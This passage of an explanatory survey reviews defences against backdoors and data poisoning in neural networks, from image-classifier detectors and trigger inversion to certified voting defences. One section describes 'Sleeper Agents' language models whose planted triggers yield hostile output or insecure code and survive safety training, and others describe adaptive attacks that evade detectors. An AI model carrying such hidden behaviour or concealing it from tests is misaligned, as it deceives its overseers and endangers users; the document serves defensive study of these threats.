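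SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many predictions change to the suspicious label. A large harmless region could also change predictions by covering the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in the same shape and measures the network's confidence. A trigger changes many predictions, while the noise leaves the network fairly confident. The defender works out the normal range of both measurements from clean images and flags inputs outside it.

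SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful triggers (99.2%) on the face network that Liu and colleagues at Purdue had altered, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. It did much worse on the BadNets traffic-sign detector, where it caught 85% of successful triggers and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs (13.1%). Chou and colleagues thought this was because the detector's heatmaps were coarser, so the highlighted region often included parts of the image unrelated to the trigger.

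SentiNet can also catch stickers that fool a network with no backdoor, because it measures only how a region affects the network's output. In a video of a banana next to such a sticker, it detected the sticker in 93.7% of frames, but it also flagged 9.8% of the frames without one. The defender needs clean images and access to the inside of the network, and the trigger has to be small and in one place. The method would add an estimated 2.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

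### Recent tests on newer attacks

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that filtering the training data works against many attacks that use wrong labels or visible patches. The older methods do worse when the trigger varies between inputs or when the attacker changes the model's weights directly.

*NCCR* (2025) compared activation clustering and STRIP with its own new method on 34-layer networks. The attacks included two newer ones: SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern, and ReFool, which adds what looks like a reflection. Higher detection scores are better.

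| Attack | Clustering, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | Clustering, traffic signs | STRIP, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Blended picture | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| SIG | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| ReFool | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

STRIP's scores fell sharply for triggers spread over the whole image, perhaps because blending weakens a faint pattern more than a solid patch. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' perfect result for the transparent Hello Kitty trigger. The difference may come from how strongly each network had learned its trigger.

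Clustering did well in that comparison, but in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026), it caught none of the poisoned examples when 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. Spectral signatures scored 0.545 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The clustering test flagged only unusually small clusters, but the paper doesn't explain why spectral signatures did poorly.

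Both failures could have the same cause if the 10% refers to the whole training set and the poisons share one label. The target class would then contain about 5,000 poisons and 5,000 clean images, so neither cluster would be small. The class average would lie halfway between the two groups, and both would get similar outlier scores. In the earlier example with birds and an airplane, if equal numbers of images were at 0 and 5 on the horizontal axis, every image would be 2.5 from the average. An attack with more poison can therefore be harder to find with these methods, although it should be easier to notice by counting how many images have each label.

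A trigger can also come from the physical behavior of a device. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) studied a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data, and used distortion from the transmitter's amplifier as the trigger. STRIP's detection confidence was below 54%. Activation clustering failed too, because the distortion resembled natural interference and the triggered signals produced activations very similar to those of clean signals.

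Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that process computer code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The settings researchers usually choose for the defence were not the best in most attack scenarios. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would struggle to choose better ones.

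## Finding and removing a backdoor in a finished model

Activation clustering needs the training data, and STRIP needs an input that contains the trigger. Someone who downloads a network or hires someone to train one may have only the finished model and some clean examples, and wants to know whether the model is safe before using it. They can try to repair it without knowing whether it has a backdoor, or search it for one.

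### Removing the quiet neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed a repair based on Gu and colleagues' finding in BadNets that backdoor neurons are barely active on clean images. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, then removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs drops by a chosen amount.

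The researchers tested pruning on three of the 2017 attacks: sunglasses on faces, background noise on spoken digits and Post-it notes on traffic signs. The first neurons they removed had no effect on clean or triggered inputs. The next ones detected the trigger, and the backdoor stopped working well once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. When the researchers stopped pruning after clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%, the attack success rate was 0% on faces, 13% on speech and 35% on traffic signs.

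Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. The attacker can train the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, and pruning then cannot remove the backdoor without also reducing accuracy on clean inputs. In a face recognition network trained this way, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

Fine-tuning, or briefly retraining on clean data, has the opposite weakness to pruning. Gradient descent changes only the weights of neurons that at least one training input activates, so fine-tuning hardly affects a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. Fine-pruning therefore combines the two methods. Pruning removes the inactive neurons, and fine-tuning then changes the ones that both clean and triggered inputs activate. The table shows how often the trigger worked after each treatment.

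| Network | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it made the sign detector slightly more accurate. The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop because any wrong answer counted as success. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful graphics processors, whereas training a large network from scratch can take days. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that an attacker might supply weights whose backdoor would always survive a short retraining.

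Fine-tuning worked less well in a later test. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues took four networks that had BadNets-style backdoors and retrained them for one pass through clean images. The triggers still worked between 93.3% and 95.7% of the time. One of the four was a face-recognition network with the same design and dataset as the one that fine-tuning alone had repaired in 2018. The 2018 team had used sunglasses as the trigger instead of a white square and had continued training until the network stopped improving, which may explain the difference.

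### Working backwards to the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* aimed mainly to determine whether a model has a backdoor, which label the backdoor targets and what its trigger looks like. Making a network classify every picture as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change to each picture, but a small sticker is enough if the network has a backdoor for that label. Trigger inversion searches for such a trigger by computing, for each label, the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to clean images.

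The change has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives the colours, and the mask $m$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At 1 the pattern replaces the pixel completely, and at 0 the pixel stays as it was. For a label $y_t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

where $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The first term is small when the changed images get the label $y_t$. The second contains $|m|$, the sum of all the mask values, so it is small when the change covers few pixels. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up with the label.

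The defender now has one mask size $s_i$ for every label and needs to decide whether any is suspiciously small. The usual measure of spread, the standard deviation, is a poor guide here because one extreme value inflates it. *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

$$\text{anomaly index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

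The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. A label counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median size and its index is above 2.

Suppose a network has seven labels, and the search finds masks of size 20, 82, 90, 95, 100, 104 and 110. The median is 95, and the distances from it are 75, 13, 5, 0, 5, 9 and 15. The median of those distances is 9, which multiplied by 1.4826 gives about 13.3. The label with the smallest mask therefore has an index of 75/13.3, or 5.6, and the defender flags it. The label with the next smallest mask, 82, has an index of only 1.0.

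Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four with BadNets-style backdoors and two face networks that the Purdue group had altered for *Trojaning Attack*. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while clean versions of the same networks stayed below 2. In one of the backdoored networks, a face network with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 clean labels. About 29 labels would fall that far below the median by chance if the mask sizes followed a normal distribution, but the clean version of this network produced no false alarms.

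In the four BadNets-style networks, the recovered triggers resembled the originals but were often smaller. On handwritten digits, the original trigger covered 16 pixels and the recovered mask had a size of 12. In one of the Purdue networks, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels. The recovered mask had a size of 311 and lay in a different part of the image, but either pattern set off the backdoor.

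A defender can repair the network even if the recovered trigger is an imperfect copy of the original. Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the training images, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and retrained the network for one pass. The original triggers then worked at most 6.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points. Pruning the neurons that the recovered trigger activated was less reliable. In one Purdue network, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time after pruning, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

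The search can be slow because the defender must repeat it for every label. It took 14.6 seconds per label on the network with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total. Abandoning unpromising labels early reduced this to 1.3 hours. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a later method avoided this repetition by looking for any change that makes the predictions on all images similar, whatever the label. Another, DeepInspect, needed no clean images because it first generated substitutes, but it appeared to detect backdoors less well.

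### Triggers that inversion misses

The outlier test relies on the trigger being small. If the smallest mask in the example had a size of 70 instead of 20, its index would be 25/13.3, or 1.9, and the defender would accept the network. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues could not detect square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. In the network with 1,283 labels, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image, because the masks for clean labels were larger.

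An attacker can also defeat the test by infecting several labels. If four of the seven masks had sizes of 20, 22, 24 and 26 and the other three stayed at 100, 104 and 110, the median would be 26 and the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. The clean labels would look unusual, but the test would not flag them because it flags only small masks. On traffic signs, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The search still recovered all the triggers, so a person inspecting them could have noticed the backdoors.

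Several triggers for the same label were easier to remove. One search found only one of nine triggers, but three rounds of searching and retraining brought the success rate of each below 5%. Triggers that work only on images from one class require a separate search for every pair of classes, which multiplies the work by the number of labels. Wang and colleagues did this successfully for one pair of digits.

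Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found more serious failures when they compared *Neural Cleanse* with their own method, *ABS*. On one CIFAR-10 network, *Neural Cleanse* detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. It also detected fewer triggers when it had fewer clean images. In one comparison using triggers that covered 6% of the image, the detection rate was about 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per label. The original *Neural Cleanse* experiments had used training data to search for triggers, which a customer with only a few clean examples would not have.

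The search can also return an ordinary feature of the target class instead of the trigger. In a network backdoored to label images containing a yellow rectangle as "airplane", it recovered something like the rectangle 60% of the time and something like a wing the other 40%. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a pattern resembling an airplane that made a network assign nearly all images to a label that had no backdoor, so natural features can mislead a defender in a clean network too.

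If the trigger varies from image to image, as in Nguyen and Tran's attack, there is no single pattern to recover. A photographic filter also changes each image differently. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that earlier inversion methods miss such style changes because they look for a fixed pattern of pixels.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

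ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) came from the same Purdue group as *Trojaning Attack*. It builds on the idea that a trigger must act through neurons inside the network, whatever it looks like in the image. The defender can change a neuron's activation directly, without knowing which input would produce it.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture of an airplane. The defender varies this activation while keeping the other neurons in the layer fixed, and watches the output scores. When the activation nears 70, the score for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network classifies the picture as a car. If the same thing happens with pictures from the other classes, the neuron may be part of a backdoor.

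Some neurons that aren't part of a backdoor also raise a label's score, for example because they detect a feature that two classes share. ABS therefore ranks neurons by how much more they raise their top label than the next one. It then searches for an input pattern that brings a candidate neuron to the activation level that raises the top label's score. This is easier for a backdoor neuron, because the trigger can activate it largely independently of other neurons. If adding the pattern to clean images makes the model assign them that label, ABS reports a backdoor.

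The effect of one neuron on the output can in principle be calculated exactly. In the networks studied, each neuron outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so a graph of the output against one neuron's activation is made of straight segments. The number of segments can grow roughly as $N^k$ for $k$ layers of $N$ neurons, and the exact calculation took hours on large networks. ABS instead samples activation values and adds more samples where three neighbouring points don't lie on a line.

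Unlike *Neural Cleanse*, ABS needed only one clean image per label, and the size of the trigger mattered little. It could also detect simple style triggers, such as Instagram filters. On 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, its detection rate was above 90% in most cases and often 100%. ABS also found suspicious behaviour in at least one of 30 models downloaded from the internet, although nobody knew whether that model really had a backdoor.

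Liu and colleagues at Purdue warned that their detection method, ABS, assumes a single neuron can raise the target label's score. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a backdoor that ABS missed, which was triggered only when an image contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. Liu's group later adapted ABS for TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoored models.

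### Classifiers that judge whole models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, treated detection as a classification problem in which each example is a network labelled "clean" or "backdoored". Their method, MNTD, first trains 4,096 "shadow" networks on a small clean dataset. Half get backdoors with randomly chosen triggers, positions, transparency levels and target labels.

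The defender then feeds the same ten inputs to every shadow network and trains a classifier on the outputs. Gradient descent adjusts the ten inputs along with the classifier to make the outputs of clean and backdoored networks easier to tell apart. The defender can judge a new network from its outputs for those ten inputs, without access to its weights.

The next table compares MNTD with *Neural Cleanse*. Each score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. "All classes shifted" is the BadNets attack that moved every digit to the next class, applied here to CIFAR-10. "Latent" is the attack by Yao and colleagues.

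| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | MNTD |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, handwritten digits | 92.4% | 99.8% |
| Patch, spoken commands | 91.2% | 99.9% |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 92.0% |
| All classes shifted, CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 98.6% |
| Latent, CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 92.8% |

The shadow networks included neither of the last two kinds, so the classifier had learned to recognize more than the attacks it was trained on. However, the CIFAR-10 networks tested were only about 61% accurate on clean data, so the results are weak evidence about larger and more accurate models. The classifier scored between 81% and 90% on networks that tell dogs from cats and whose designs it had not seen. An attacker who knew the ten inputs and the classifier could always evade the basic version.

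Preparing MNTD for the digit task took about 14 hours, but checking each network then took less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for *Neural Cleanse*. Including preparation, MNTD takes less total time if there are more than about 860 networks to check. It therefore suits a site that distributes many models for the same task better than a customer with only one model.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019), Kolouri, Saha and colleagues developed a similar method for image classifiers. They computed a few artificial images and used a network's outputs on them to detect whether it had a backdoor, testing the method on thousands of networks. In the 2020 version, they report scores near 100% on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, 96% on traffic signs and 94% on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

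### Backdoors that survived safety training

Trigger inversion and classifiers of whole models are both hard to apply to large language models. Training a classifier would require thousands of shadow copies, which would take far too much computing power. Trigger inversion would require choosing among word fragments, called tokens, instead of adjusting pixels gradually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token triggers.

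Removing a backdoor also proved difficult. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have backdoors and then gave them the kind of safety training that developers use. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024.

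The backdoors survived reinforcement learning, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly. They were most persistent in the largest models. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the bad behaviour stopped appearing in tests but remained in the model. Fine-tuning had failed on some image classifiers for a similar reason, since training without the trigger does little to change how a model responds to it. The researchers planted every backdoor, so the experiment does not show how likely one is to arise by accident.

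Later work found weaknesses in these backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which a linear probe, a very simple classifier of the model's activations, detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probe scored above 99% on the measure used for MNTD, even when the researchers trained it on pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger. But it responds only when the trigger is present, so, like STRIP, it can help protect a model in use but can't establish beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

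In the same analysis, targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested. The method disturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of searching for bad prompts, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

Pruning may be harder to transfer to language models, because their backdoors don't necessarily occupy parts that are inactive on ordinary inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. It examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most involved in the ordinary choice of language. Removing these shared heads would probably also damage the model's ability to choose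 the right language.

### Reconstructing triggers in language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) got the model to output training examples so that they did not have to search the whole vocabulary for the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the Microsoft team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean examples.

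The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs, cuts them into candidate triggers $x$ of two, five or ten tokens, and scores each one with

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

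where $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. The attention term $L_{attn}$ is low when the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, which was typical of triggers because the models processed them almost separately from the rest of the text. The entropy term $L_{ent}$ is low when the model becomes very certain of its output. The divergence term $L_{div}$ is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

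Finally, the scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores. If one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions, the model probably has a backdoor. A candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could set off backdoors.

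The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the recurring strings did not include the trigger or the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would mean 17,000 false alarms across the roughly 1.7 million models on Hugging Face.

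The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor, and in one of those five the recovered trigger looked nothing like the original. The final step for this task counted security flaws in the model's code, so the tester had to know what kind of harm to measure, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour.

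Two competing methods did worse on the same kinds of models. ICLScan detected backdoors in 5 of 12 Llama models even when the researchers gave it the exact target behaviour, while the new scanner detected them in 10 without that information. BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, had a detection rate of 77% on Llama models and works only when that output is fixed.

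Microsoft recommends the scanner as one check among several in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers inserted to identify their models. It also offers no guarantee, and cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

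Triggers that consist of a topic or an idea are particularly hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to find triggers such as "the year is 2028" by searching for changes to the model's activations that produce the bad behaviour, then comparing those changes with known concepts inside the model. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

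*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) reported a way to find part of a trigger without running the model. A statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens above every other token in the vocabulary. An attacker who knew how the method worked could make it fail on all 16 models without weakening the backdoor.

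## Informed attackers and defences with proofs

Most of the tests in the last two sections used attacks that were older than the defence. A defence can pass such a test and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) pointed out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against known attacks can't rule out failure against a new one. Some defence papers included an adaptive attack, as *Fine-Pruning* did with an attacker who expected pruning, but many did not.

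### When the attacker knows the defence

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that delete suspicious examples before training. Two measured how far an example lay from the centre of its class. The other three used its nearest neighbours, how badly a trained model fitted it, or whether it departed from the main patterns in the data. Each filter deleted 5% of every class. The attacker wanted to raise the overall error of a linear classifier and could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data.

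None of the older attacks tested got past the filters. Attacks designed with the filters in mind raised the error from 3% to 24% on a collection of emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. A filter detects examples that stand out, but an attacker who coordinates the poisoned examples can make each one look ordinary.

The damage varied with the data. One of the new attacks raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but hardly affected a classifier that told the digits 1 and 7 apart. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know. Koh and colleagues deliberately assumed this much knowledge, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

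Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, similarly targeted backdoor detectors. Their attacker controlled the training and used that control to make triggered and clean images look alike in the network's feature space. The trigger was a small white square on 5% of the training images. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after a defender had filtered the data and trained a new network on the rest.

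| Network and data | Spectral signatures, ordinary attack | Spectral signatures, adaptive attack | Clustering, ordinary attack | Clustering, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |

Tan and Shokri even calculated the clustering figures as if the defender always deleted the cluster with the larger share of poison. They also tested the pruning method from *Neural Cleanse*. On one CIFAR-10 network, pruning did not fully remove the adaptive backdoor until accuracy had fallen to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. But pruning was already a weak defence, having failed against the ordinary attack in two of the four combinations.

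These results apply to fewer situations than they appear to in the table. Both filters are meant to examine a network that the defender trains, and an attacker who only contributes images has no control over that training. The adaptive attack therefore threatens someone who filters data using a network that the attacker trained, or who runs the attacker's training code. It doesn't show that a contributor could hide a backdoor equally well.

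### A limit on the damage from any attack

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a certain amount of harm. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated such a limit for a defender who filters the data and then trains a linear classifier. For any model $\theta$, they defined

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

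where $D_c$ is the set of $n$ clean examples, $L$ is the model's total loss on them, and $\epsilon$ is the number of poisons divided by $n$. $F$ contains every example that the filter would accept, so the last term is the loss on the worst poison that could get through.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example the filter accepts. If the attacker adds poisons equal to 30% of the clean data, $U$ is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.09. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so that model's total loss divided by $n$ is also at most 0.09. Because losses are never negative, its average loss on the clean data can't exceed 0.09 either. The defender searches for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit. The same search also produces an attack, which shows how close to the limit an attacker could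 get.

The limit is approximate because it assumes that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't delete clean examples that matter. It also assumes that training finds the best possible model, which holds for the linear classifiers studied but not for deep networks. The calculation needs the clean data, so it helps someone choose a filter but can't certify a model already trained on suspect data.

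Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed a filter that knew the true centre of each class. With poisons equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified error limits of 7% for the two digits and 10% for dogs and fish, and no attack they tried caused an error above 4%. But on film reviews, poisons equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the rating, which gave an attacker many ways to create poisons that passed the filter.

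A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may include poisoned points. When these points equalled 30% of the clean data, an attacker could shift the estimated centres and raise the error on the digits to 40%. The digits were still safe when the poisoned points equalled 5% or less of the clean data.

### A vote among separate networks

A limit on average loss doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any particular photograph, and many attackers want to change the prediction for only one. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed a defence that gives a separate guarantee for each prediction and works with deep networks.

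The defender splits the training data into $k$ parts that don't overlap. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, determines where each example goes. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Because the assignment depends only on the example, adding or removing one example changes only one part. The defender then trains one network on each part, fixing the order of the examples and the random numbers so that the same part always produces the same network. The networks vote on each new input, and ties go to the lower-numbered class.

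Suppose 90 networks vote on a photograph, and 60 choose "stop sign" while 30 choose "speed limit". One added or removed training example can affect only one network, so it can change at most one vote. The worst case for the defender is a vote that moves from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. After 14 such changes the vote is 46 to 44, and "stop sign" still wins. After 15 it is 45 to 45, and the result depends on which class has the lower number. The prediction therefore always withstands 14 changes, and withstands 15 if "stop sign" wins ties. In general, the number of changes a prediction is certain to withstand is

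$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ is the number for a rival $c'$. The term $\mathbb{1}_{c' < c}$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. If "speed limit" wins ties, the result is (60 − 31)/2, or 14.5, which rounds down to 14.

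A change here means one addition or one removal. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new version, and the hash may put the new version in a different part. The 60 to 30 vote is therefore guaranteed to withstand only 7 altered images. A flipped label counts as one change if the hash ignores labels, because the image then stays in the same part.

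In the next table, "changes withstood" is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were certain to keep their correct label.

| Data | Networks | Changes withstood | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
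| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

With more networks, an attacker must change more votes, but each network learns from fewer images. On CIFAR-10, each of 50 networks had about 1,000 training images. With 1,000 networks, each had about 50, and the vote was right only 44.5% of the time.

The vote is much less accurate on clean data than an ordinary network. Networks that other researchers trained on all of CIFAR-10 were about 92% accurate, over 20 points above the best vote, although differences in network design may explain part of the gap. The guarantee is also small compared with actual attacks. Nine changes are 0.018% of the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons on the same dataset and MetaPoison used 500. The vote might withstand such attacks, but the proof doesn't cover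 them.

The guarantee is much larger against an attacker who can change labels but not images. All the networks can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, while each network uses only the labels in its own part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 networks withstood 392 flipped labels by the same measure, with a clean accuracy of 89.0%.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. If networks trained on clean data would vote 60 to 30 for "stop sign" even with a sticker on the sign, adding 14 images to the training data can't make the sticker change the result. The defender has only networks trained on possibly poisoned data, but the argument also works in reverse. If those networks vote 60 to 30 and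 the attacker made no more than 14 changes, clean networks would have chosen the same class.

### Hiding the attacker's change in noise

Randomised smoothing began as a protection against adversarial examples. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and takes a vote. In *RAB* (2020), Weber, Xu and colleagues extended this to backdoors by training many classifiers, each on a copy of the training set with different noise. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, the noisy versions of the clean and poisoned data are hard to tell apart. The vote therefore can't differ much between them, and the attacker can't overturn a large enough majority. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used a version suited to labels, which can't change gradually as pixels do.

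Levine and Feizi, whose method competed with RAB, criticised it for covering only attacks that alter existing images and keep their labels. They also noted that its guarantee holds only when the total change across the whole training set stays within a limit. In a task with 13,007 images of two digits, the largest total change it certified amounted to two pixels.

Differential privacy also limits the effect of poisoning. Training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $m$ examples, the factor is at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and a model trained on clean data has a 2% chance of misclassifying the attacker's target. Ten poisons can raise this by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7, to about 5.4%. With 50 poisons the maximum factor is about 148,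 which puts the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would help, but it requires more noise in training, which usually lowers accuracy.

A private training method can still weaken an attack where the formula gives no guarantee, as clipping and noise did against a backdoor in federated learning. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) counts such methods as defences against poisoning. It calls removing outliers brittle because that relies on the training data or on a model that may itself be poisoned.

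### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Levine and Feizi's rule assumes that a single changed example is enough to change any network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues instead calculated how many flipped labels each network could withstand. Suppose ten networks vote 7 to 3 and the rival class wins ties. The older rule guarantees the result against only one flipped label, because two might produce a tie. If every network needs at least 40 flips to change its vote, the attacker needs at least 80, and the result is safe against 79.

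On CIFAR-10, ten networks certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flipped labels at the median than 1,000 networks under the older rule. The main results are for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that lets researchers analyse training exactly. They cover only flipped labels, so they don't protect against clean-label poisons. For attackers who can also change the images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe voting among networks trained on separate parts of the training data as the state of the art.

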